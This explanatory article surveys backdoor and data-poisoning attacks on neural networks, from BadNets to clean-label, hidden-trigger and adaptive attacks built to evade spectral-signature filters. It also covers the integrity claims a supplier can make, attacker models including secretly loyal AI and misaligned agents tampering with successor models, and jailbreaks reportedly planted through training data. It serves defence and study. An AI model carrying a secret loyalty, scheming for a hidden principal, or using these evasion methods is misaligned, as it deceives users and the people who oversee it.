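# Backdoor attacks on neural networks and the integrity guarantees needed against them

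## What a backdoor is

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a question, or a situation that the input describes. It makes the model do something an attacker chose in advance, called the target behaviour. On inputs without the trigger, the model does its ordinary job about as well as a model with no backdoor. A backdoor is a breach of integrity because someone has secretly changed the model, its data or its training.

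Few organisations that use neural networks build them entirely on their own. Most gather training data from the web, rent other people's computers, or download a finished model and adapt it, and any of these practices can give an outsider the chance to tamper with the model. Hugging Face, a public repository, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model is trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, a short phrase at the start of the prompt makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, it still answers correctly about 88% of the time, as it did before.

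### How a network learns a second rule

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

A training program, not a person, sets the network's weights. The developer collects examples with known answers, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The program then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. After training, the developer tests the network on a validation set of examples held back from training and puts it into use if the score is good enough.

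Training of this kind pushes towards low loss on the examples supplied, and towards the rule the developer had in mind only as far as the examples determine it. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, illustrate this with a spam filter. An attacker takes ordinary spam, adds an inconspicuous mark to each message, labels the messages "not spam" and gets them into the training set. A filter can fit all the training data by learning the usual signs of spam, plus an exception for the mark.

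There is room for the exception because clean data may not constrain every weight. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every clean image. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, so the weight on that pixel could take any value without affecting the output on clean images. If some training images have the pixel lit and all carry the same label, training can reduce its error by making that weight large, and the predictions on clean images need not change.

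Manoj and Blum prove a more general version. When real data fill only part of the space of possible inputs, a trigger can lie in the unused part, and a learner that simply minimises training error ends up with what they call "two classifiers in one". They measure the available room by memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on real data. Some natural learning problems leave no such room, and the attack fails on them. In their main attack result, the number of poisoned examples that suffices does not grow with the amount of clean data. This matters to defenders because a tiny poisoned share of a huge dataset can be enough. The proofs concern problems with two classes, however, and deep networks are messier.

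Ordinary tests miss the second rule because the validation set contains no triggers, so the score reflects only the rule for clean inputs. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either, since the network fits the poisoned examples too. A tester would need an input with the trigger to see the backdoor work, and only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

### BadNets

The classic demonstration of a backdoor is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits it with the first backdoor poisoning attack, though *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points to a Trojan that Geigel hid in a network's weights in 2013.

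Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, or who downloads one. The user fixes the architecture (the number and kind of layers) and accepts the network if it scores well enough on a private validation set. The user would notice if an attacker added a separate trigger detector, so Gu and colleagues tested whether the weights of an unaltered architecture could both perform the intended task and detect the trigger.

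The researchers began with handwritten digits, which a network trained only on clean images classified with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a small bright mark in a corner that was dark in every clean image. They added marked copies of training images with false labels to the training set, then trained a network on the mixture. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to output the false digit for at most 0.09% of marked images.

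In a more demanding variant, the network had to read each marked digit as the next one up, which meant recognising the digit and then shifting it. It failed on only 0.56% of marked images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor. The same architecture could evidently learn both the normal rule and the backdoor rule.

The road-sign test more closely resembled a real danger. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They trained three networks to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker on it about the size of a sticky note, with a different sticker for each network.

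| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues concluded that all three backdoored networks would pass validation, and the average accuracies support this. But in the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by twelve points. A user who could compare the network class by class with one without a backdoor could have noticed a problem, but the user in the experiment had only a pass mark. The researchers also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the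 trigger can work outside a dataset, but not how often it does.

The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the network for another task. They acted as a user who downloads a backdoored network trained on American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones, using only clean Swedish images. As was common practice, they kept the early layers, which pick out edges and shapes, and retrained the last ones from scratch. On clean Swedish signs, the adapted network scored 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from an original without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor.

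The backdoor survived retraining because the neurons that detected the trigger were in the layers that were kept. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in the last of these layers that responded only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons still responded after retraining. But the trigger now lowered accuracy by only about nine points, whereas before retraining it had almost always caused a wrong answer. The better-known figure in the abstract, a 25% drop, matches a strengthened version of the attack. That version lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which makes the attack easier to notice.

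BadNets is an old attack, and its visible patches and wrong labels make it about the easiest for a defender to face. In its digit experiments, poisoned images made up at least a tenth of the training set. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences and found that 1% and 5% are now the usual shares of poisoned data. They also found that BadNets is still among the attacks researchers most often use to test defences.

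### Notation and measures

Suppose a training set has N examples, each an input x with a label y. The attacker alters M of them using a trigger function T, which adds the trigger to x to produce T(x). The poison rate is M/N, so poisoning 500 of 50,000 examples gives a rate of 1%. The trigger can vary from input to input, and in newer designs it often does.

Backdoor attacks fall into two families, depending on how the poisoned examples are labeled. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also replaces y with a false label, as in BadNets and the spam example. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the input, and the label stays correct. NIST regards clean-label attacks as more realistic, because the people who supply data often don't control its labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but the service assigns the label. Clean-label attacks typically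 need more poisoned examples, but the most obvious check on a dataset, looking for wrong labels, doesn't catch them.

Write f for the network, L for the loss function and y′ for the label on a poisoned example, whether false or correct. Training on the mixture then looks for the weights that minimise

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the N − M clean examples + Σ L(f(T(x)), y′) over the M poisoned ones.

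*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) splits the loss this way to show that the left-hand sum teaches the task and the right-hand sum teaches the backdoor. An honest trainer who runs the usual program on poisoned data unknowingly minimises both.

The attacker wants the model to keep its clean accuracy (the share of untriggered inputs it classifies correctly), because otherwise the user will reject it. The attacker also wants a high attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour).

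Suppose a backdoored classifier sorts images into ten classes, and the test set has 1,000 clean images of each. The model classifies 9,350 of the 10,000 images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93.5%, which alone gives a user no reason to suspect a backdoor. To measure the attack success rate, the tester sets aside the 1,000 images that already belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. The model assigns 8,820 of these to the target class, so the attack success rate is 8,820/9,000, or 98%.

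Excluding target-class images from the test, as Guo and colleagues do, avoids counting correct classifications as successful attacks. Suppose a model with no backdoor ignores the trigger and has 93.5% accuracy in every class. If the test included all 10,000 images, the model would correctly assign 935 target-class images to the target class, which alone would give it an "attack success rate" above 9%. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does use the whole test set, so small differences between rates published in different papers may be meaningless.

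A trigger can also cause errors in a clean network, one without a backdoor, by covering part of the image. In one BadNets test, where the attacker wanted any wrong answer, adding a yellow square to road signs cut the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%. A tester needs the clean network's figure to work out how much of that drop the backdoor caused.

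### Attacks that are not backdoors

Backdoors are most similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. NIST classifies these as evasion attacks. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Liu and colleagues, explains that an adversarial example exploits flaws in an honestly trained network, whereas a backdoor is in a network that has itself been compromised. To make an adversarial example, the attacker has to search for a change that happens to work, but a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and has the network learn it. Honestly trained networks also give wrong answers on strange inputs, so such errors don't prove tampering.

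Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST points out, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will process. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and ends when the text is removed, whereas a backdoor remains in the weights and can be triggered again. The two can look alike from the model's behaviour, since in both cases a piece of text causes behaviour the user did not want.

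Malware in a model file is also different from a backdoor, but people confuse the two because both can arrive in a downloaded model. The malware harms the computer when the file is loaded, before the network makes any predictions. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when someone opens the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation warns of this and advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle models in March 2025.

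The SafeTensors format stores only the values of the weights, so it can't carry that kind of code. It doesn't prevent backdoors, because a backdoor consists of weight values. A file can therefore pass every malware scan and still contain a network that classifies stop signs as speed limit signs.

### Three routes in

Abad and colleagues distinguish three ways to put a backdoor into a model. An attacker can poison the data by planting or altering examples that someone else will later train on. An attacker can also tamper with the training process, for instance by changing the code that computes the loss, so that even clean data produce a backdoored model. Or an attacker can directly change the weights of a finished model or a saved copy, and then inspecting the training data and code will not reveal the backdoor.

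## Stating the guarantee and the attacker it must hold against

When a supplier says a model has no backdoor, the customer should ask what the supplier checked. Taken literally, the statement covers every feature an input could contain, and nobody can test them all. A supplier can instead offer evidence for one or more of four narrower claims, but the usual evidence for each does not rule out a backdoor.

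### Four claims that pass for "no backdoor"

A provenance claim is that the model's weights W were produced by running the declared training program A on the declared data D. In symbols, W = A(D, r), where r is the program's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes supporting such a claim with cryptographically signed metadata on the training and the data, with a verified checksum at each stage. A checksum, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so a customer can check the delivered weights by comparing their hash with the signed one.

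Even a perfect record doesn't rule out a backdoor. If an attacker planted poisoned pages on the web and the developer unknowingly scraped them, those pages are part of D, and training correctly on D produces a backdoored model.

A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated amount of the training data is poisoned. Let f_D be the model that results from training on D. For an input x and a bound of k examples, the certificate establishes that

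f_D(x) = f_D′(x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most k examples.

If the attacker altered k examples or fewer, the clean dataset is one of those D′, so the prediction on x is the one the model would have made without the attack. This holds for any trigger, which a search cannot guarantee. But the guarantee covers only x, applies only when at most k examples were altered, and assumes that nobody tampered with the training code or the weights. The prediction may also still be wrong, since clean networks make mistakes too.

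Test evidence is weaker and much more common. It shows that someone searched a set of candidate triggers, such as small image patches, and found none that raised the attack success rate above a chosen level. Triggers outside that set remain possible. If a developer can guarantee that nobody has altered the stored training data, Banerjee suggests widening the search by running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, because the poisoned examples should contain the trigger. This would take a lot of compute, and the tester may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It could also miss an inductive backdoor, where the model learns both the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising from harmless-looking examples, so neither has to appear in the data.

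The last claim is that the model has been repaired, meaning that someone has treated it, for instance by retraining it on clean data, and any backdoor it had no longer works. A developer can make this claim without finding a trigger, which makes it attractive but hard to verify. Measuring the attack success rate before and after treatment requires a trigger, so researchers usually test repairs on backdoors they planted themselves. The customer then has to assume that an unknown backdoor would respond the same way. That assumption needs evidence, because the road-sign backdoor in BadNets partly survived retraining on clean Swedish signs.

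### Who the attacker is

These claims mean little until the supplier says which attackers they are meant to hold against. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe the attackers that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models should expect. They start from the three classic aims of information security. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a backdoor breaches integrity, and knocking a data centre offline breaches availability. Companies already work on availability because outages cost money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping weights confidential. Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for integrity, which they define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour.

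They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker's interests. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect with performance tests, although Banerjee concedes elsewhere that some damage might show up in real use but not on benchmarks.

Systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, is a mild form of subversion. Evaluators can find it by asking many political questions because it appears without a trigger. What Banerjee and Aarne call basic backdoors are the next step up in severity. One of their examples is an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker, and then fails to engage the target.

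The more widely a basic backdoor applies, the harder it is for an attacker to hide. The report opens with a fictional coding agent that inserts subtle bugs whenever it works on American software. Banerjee doubts that such a backdoor would go unnoticed, because testers would trigger it constantly before release. A backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only code containing that phrase.

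Secret loyalties are at the far end. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper places such models on two scales: how broad the conditions that activate the loyalty are, and how much discretion the model has over what it does. The cases range from an ordinary backdoor, with a narrow trigger and a fixed action, to a model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal.

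Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models near that extreme, which need no specific trigger. Strictly speaking, such a model has no backdoor in the sense used here, so a search for triggers could correctly find none. Defenders can instead consider who would benefit from the loyalty, since there are far fewer states, companies and individuals who might plausibly arrange one than there are possible triggers. Knowing the beneficiary may not be enough, though. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), detection improved once auditors knew the beneficiary but stayed low.

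It is unclear whether anyone has already planted a secret loyalty in a deployed model. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon acquire them. Kwon and colleagues point to narrow loyalties that researchers have trained into open-weight models, and to a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The deployed model's behaviour alone doesn't establish a secret loyalty, because by Forethought's account of the definition, someone must have caused the favouritism on purpose.

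Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states first among potential attackers, since they have the motive, the money and a record of attacking industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, especially executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. They also include misaligned AI agents that might tamper with the training of their successors, and terrorist organisations, which they expect to be limited to crude poisoning of public data. They leave out criminals who are after money, reasoning that ransomware and theft pay better. This omission is reasonable for frontier models, but criminals are the obvious attackers to consider for a spam filter or a malware scanner.

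They also propose three levels of security standards, adapted from RAND's, that a supplier can use to state how strong an attacker the guarantee covers. The lowest level is meant to stop about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. The middle level is meant to stop about a hundred people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the highest a thousand people working for several years with a budget close to $1 billion.

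### Why data poisoning comes first

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning above other ways of compromising a model because they consider the others relatively easy to detect. They also point out that poisoning can be easy to attempt. Developers scrape public sources for much of their pre-training data, the text from which a language model first learns. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to poison that data without breaking into anything. But the attacker has little control over what happens next. Filters may remove the poisoned text, the developer may not select it, and later training may wear away its effect.

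Post-training data, the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining to shape a model's behaviour, mostly come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider. An insider can study the filters and design poisoned data to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet these data less carefully because they associate poisoning with the open internet.

A calculation in the report illustrates how good a filter would have to be. In an earlier experiment, 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 287,000 tokens in total, were enough to backdoor a language model. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, 287 million tokens, for the same amount to get through. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

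The percentage is alarming, but the filter also raises the number of documents the attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. The calculation extrapolates from models of at most 13 billion parameters to a hypothetical one with 5 trillion, and it assumes that each document has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the filter. Documents built in the same way are more likely to pass or fail together, so a filter that doesn't detect the method may let all 250 through.

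The claim that other attacks are easier to detect may not hold when the attacker changes the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne's two examples of easily detected changes are both crude sabotage. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the loss jump compared with saved checkpoints. BadNets showed that weights can contain a backdoor while average accuracy stays about the same, so an attacker who changes weights to insert a backdoor need not cause a jump in the loss. Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may not compare the loss with saved checkpoints at all.

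Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one, because no check on the data can catch a swap. Their ranking fits a company that trains a frontier model on scraped text, but an organisation that downloads a finished model from a public repository has more reason to worry about the weights.

### The DeepSeek example

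Banerjee and Aarne cite a case from 2025 to show that such attacks already happen. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories used to train it. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by the people involved, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) for more than 25 models. Months later, R1 produced unrestricted output when a request mentioned Pliny and asked it to free itself in the same way. Figueroa and Pliny report that this worked without a live internet connection, and infer that R1 must have learned from the repository.

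The inference is plausible, but the post contains no training records that would confirm it. It also doesn't report the number of attempts or any control, such as the same request with an unknown name in place of Pliny's, or put to a model not trained on the repository. Without a control, a reader can't tell a backdoor from an ordinary jailbreak that happens to mention a famous jailbreaker.

In a similar stunt at about the same time, Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, an Alibaba model, to produce obscene lyrics. This time, Pliny said the model's search tool had found instructions that Pliny had "seeded into the internet months ago". In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks classed this as indirect prompt injection. Simonovich added that it would be data poisoning if a model learned from the repositories in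 training. For R1, the only basis for choosing between these two explanations is the statement that the model was offline.

Banerjee's earlier post is more cautious than the report. It doesn't mention DeepSeek, and its example is Grok 4. Banerjee believes Pliny backdoored that model inadvertently, because its training data from the social network X were full of Pliny's jailbreaks. Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. So the DeepSeek case is a credible anecdote about public text affecting a deployed model, but weak evidence that anyone deliberately planted a backdoor. Controlled experiments better support ranking poisoning first.

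### Matching the claim to the attacker's access

Budget and motive determine how hard an attacker will try, but access determines which of the four claims is relevant.

| What the attacker can change | Claim that addresses it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages only | Certificate, if the poison stays within its bound | Larger amounts of poison; inputs the certificate doesn't cover |
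| Data from a contractor | Certificate, if its bound covers everything the contractor supplied | A provenance record can identify the supplier, but can't show that the data are honest |
| Training code | Provenance, with a review of the declared code and evidence that this code ran | Malicious code that the reviewers missed |
| Stored weights | Provenance, if the weights in use match the signed hash | Tampering before anyone signed |
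| The whole training process | Test evidence and repair, by someone other than the trainer | Triggers outside the search; backdoors unlike those used to test the repair |

Certificates no longer apply once the attacker can change the code or the weights, because their proofs assume honest training. A provenance record loses most of its value when the attacker controls the whole training process, as the outside training firm does in BadNets. The attacker then writes the record too, and a signature on it proves only who signed it. Proofs of training, which would let an outsider verify that the declared process produced the weights, might restore some of that value, but they would not show that the declared data is unpoisoned.

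A developer can also restrict access. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people before anyone changes a dataset or deploys a model, and a log of every change to the data. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them. They say many of these measures slow people down, which is one reason companies don't adopt them. As a last resort, they propose AI control, which means monitoring a model and limiting its permissions in case it is compromised. This can limit the damage from a backdoor, but it is not evidence that the model lacks one.

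### What the law and the standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). "Where appropriate", their technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

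Article 15 doesn't set a poison rate, specify a test or require any particular one of the four claims. A supplier could try to comply with data filters, a trigger scan or signed checkpoints, and a customer would still have to ask which of these it had used. The article's reference to third parties also fits an outside hacker better than an executive with full authority over the system who plants a secret loyalty in it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, the separate provision for general-purpose models.

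Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product legislation listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the regulation, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

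In the United States, NIST has so far defined more terms than requirements. On 24 March 2025, it published the final version of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which covers poisoning and possible mitigations. It released a more practical document, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. According to the National Law Review, the profile extends the checks organisations make on their suppliers to the provenance and integrity of data.

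The most specific guidance is still in preparation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project, which had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until 20 October 2026, will adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to components such as training data and model weights. By that date, the project page offered a concept paper and, for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, an annotated outline. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists a separate volume for AI developers, who are best placed to keep a provenance record, and gives 2027 as the planned completion date for the series, if resources allow.

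## Checking image data for planted triggers

A provenance record can show which images a developer trained on, but not whether they are clean, so someone has to examine the data. Looking for strange marks and wrong labels would catch the poisoned images in BadNets, but attackers have since designed triggers that are much harder to spot. In response, researchers have built filters that examine how a network learns from the images. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images, each only 32 pixels wide, in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks.

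### Triggers without a visible patch

An attacker using a blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. If x is the original image, t the trigger picture and m a strength between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is (1 − m)x + mt. When m is small, no single region looks suspicious. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack success rate of 89.0% for a blended trigger with 150 poisoned images planted in CIFAR-10.

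WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, and the particular warp is the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues describe the result as hard to detect, both by eye and with many automatic detectors.

Attacks that blend in a picture or warp the image can still alter every image by the same method, which gives a defender something to search for. Sample-specific triggers, which differ from image to image, remove that common pattern. One attack uses a second network to generate them. Another, ISSBA, uses a network trained in steganography (hiding messages in pictures) to hide a string in each image, so the altered pixels differ every time. Qi and colleagues measured success rates of 97.5% for the generated triggers and 95.3% for ISSBA.

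In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) also describe an attack whose trigger doesn't need a fixed position. It targets vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and weigh how relevant each patch is to the others. They found that a trigger trained into one patch also works in neighbouring patches, whereas its position matters much more in older convolutional networks. Their attack uses this effect to make the trigger work from any patch, with an average success rate of 99.13% across four datasets. The trigger is also faint enough to be hard to see. But PASTA adjusts the trigger and the network's weights together, so the attacker has to control the training. A user who downloads the finished model can't find this backdoor by filtering their own data.

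### Clean-label attacks

Wrong labels expose many poisoned images, even when the trigger is faint. The simplest clean-label attack avoids wrong labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. It works badly because the network can already recognise those images by their ordinary features, such as a bird's wings and beak, so training only weakly links the trigger to the class. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had to poison about 70% of the target class before simple attacks of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time. By then, accuracy on that class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, which testing each class separately would reveal.

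The label-consistent attack makes the natural features of the poisoned images harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger. The attacker makes small adversarial changes to the images or uses a generative network to mix in features of other classes. The labels still look right to a person. The attack's success rate was 93.6% in Qi and colleagues' tests, but only 3.21% when Zeng and colleagues limited it to 25 poisoned images.

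In a hidden-trigger attack, the attacker keeps the trigger out of the training data and adds it to an image only when using the backdoor. To plant the backdoor, the attacker subtly alters training images of the target class so that a network represents them internally much as it represents triggered images of another class. Yasur, Lederer and colleagues (2026) survey 18 methods in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* and divide them mainly by whether the poisoned images contain the trigger.

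In Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues optimised the trigger to be a pattern that a network already associates strongly with the target class. The network has little new to learn in training, so the attack works with far less poisoned data. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some loosely related public images, but nothing from the other classes. Someone who contributes photos of themselves to a face-recognition dataset would have enough data for the attack.

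| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% |
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on clean data.

Human inspection is also unreliable. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies each examined 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned, and flagged any that looked altered or mislabelled. They missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed both the image and its label, but over 86% when the attacker had changed only the image. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%. The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images. People might do better on larger images,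 since subtle changes are hard to judge at 32 by 32 pixels, but the study used only CIFAR-10.

### Spectral signatures

Before a network predicts a class, its late layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called a representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, observed that the representations of poisoned images tend to form a separate group, even when the images don't stand out at the pixel level. Suppose an attacker marks a picture of a plane and labels it "bird". Everything else in the picture points to "plane", so the network has to respond very strongly to the mark to answer "bird", and this shifts the representation.

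The filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each class, take every image's representation R(x) from a late layer and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector.
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
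5. Remove the 1.5k highest-scoring images from every class, where k is an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose a class contains eight clean images, A to H, and two poisoned ones, P and Q. Each image's representation has only two numbers, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 minus average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
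| A | 0 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| B to G | 1 each | 7, 3, 6, 4, 6, 4 | −2 each | 4 each |
| H | 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| P (poisoned) | 10 | 5 | 7 | 49 |
| Q (poisoned) | 12 | 5 | 9 | 81 |

Feature 1 averages 3 and feature 2 averages 5. The squared distances from the average add up to 164 for feature 1 and 12 for feature 2, and the two features don't vary together, so feature 1 is the direction of greatest variation. With k = 2, the filter removes images Q, P and A, which are the two poisoned images and one of the eight clean ones.

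The total loss is larger because the defender doesn't know which class is the target, and so must filter every class. If the dataset had ten classes of ten images, the filter would remove 30 images, 28 of them clean. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 500 poisoned images means removing 750 from each class, or 7,500 in all, which is about 15% of the data. When Qi and colleagues ran the filter on unpoisoned data, it removed the same share, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

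Suppose the attacker gives P and Q a value of 1 for feature 1, like most of the clean images. The squared distances for feature 1 then add up to 2, so the filter scores images on feature 2 instead. P and Q are exactly average on feature 2, so they score zero. The filter removes three clean images and keeps both poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works reliably if the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, there is a cut-off score with less than a share ε of the clean images above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned images below it. This condition is harder to meet when the attacker plants fewer images. The averages must be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class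 is poisoned and about 24.5σ apart when 1% is, although the filter may work at smaller distances without the guarantee.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most runs, at most a handful of these images remained after filtering. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, yet the retrained network assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The filter was not useful when they applied it directly to the pixels.

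Small marks with wrong labels suit this filter well. Qi and colleagues tried it on a wider range of attacks:

| Attack | Success rate, no filter | Poisoned images removed | Success rate after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Sample-specific, generated | 97.5% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| Sample-specific, ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 1.1% |
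| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 94.4% | 40.8% |
| Adaptive blended | 76.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% |

The share of poisoned images removed was a poor guide to safety. The filter removed nearly 88% of the images poisoned with generated triggers, but the backdoor still worked most of the time. When the attack was ISSBA, the filter removed only 64% of the poisoned images, yet the backdoor almost disappeared.

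Qi and colleagues created the two adaptive attacks at the bottom of the table. They designed the poisoned data so that the network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image instead of relying on the trigger alone. Poisoned and clean images then mix in the representation, much as P and Q did in the second version of the example. SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures that uses more robust statistics, removed over 96% of the poisoned images in each of the older attacks Qi and colleagues tested, but only 6.9% and 0% in the adaptive ones. However, the poisoned images in the adaptive attacks became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues planted as many as 1,000.

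Hidden triggers also defeat the filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which the defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images and flagged 135 images in that class. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half.

### Anti-backdoor learning

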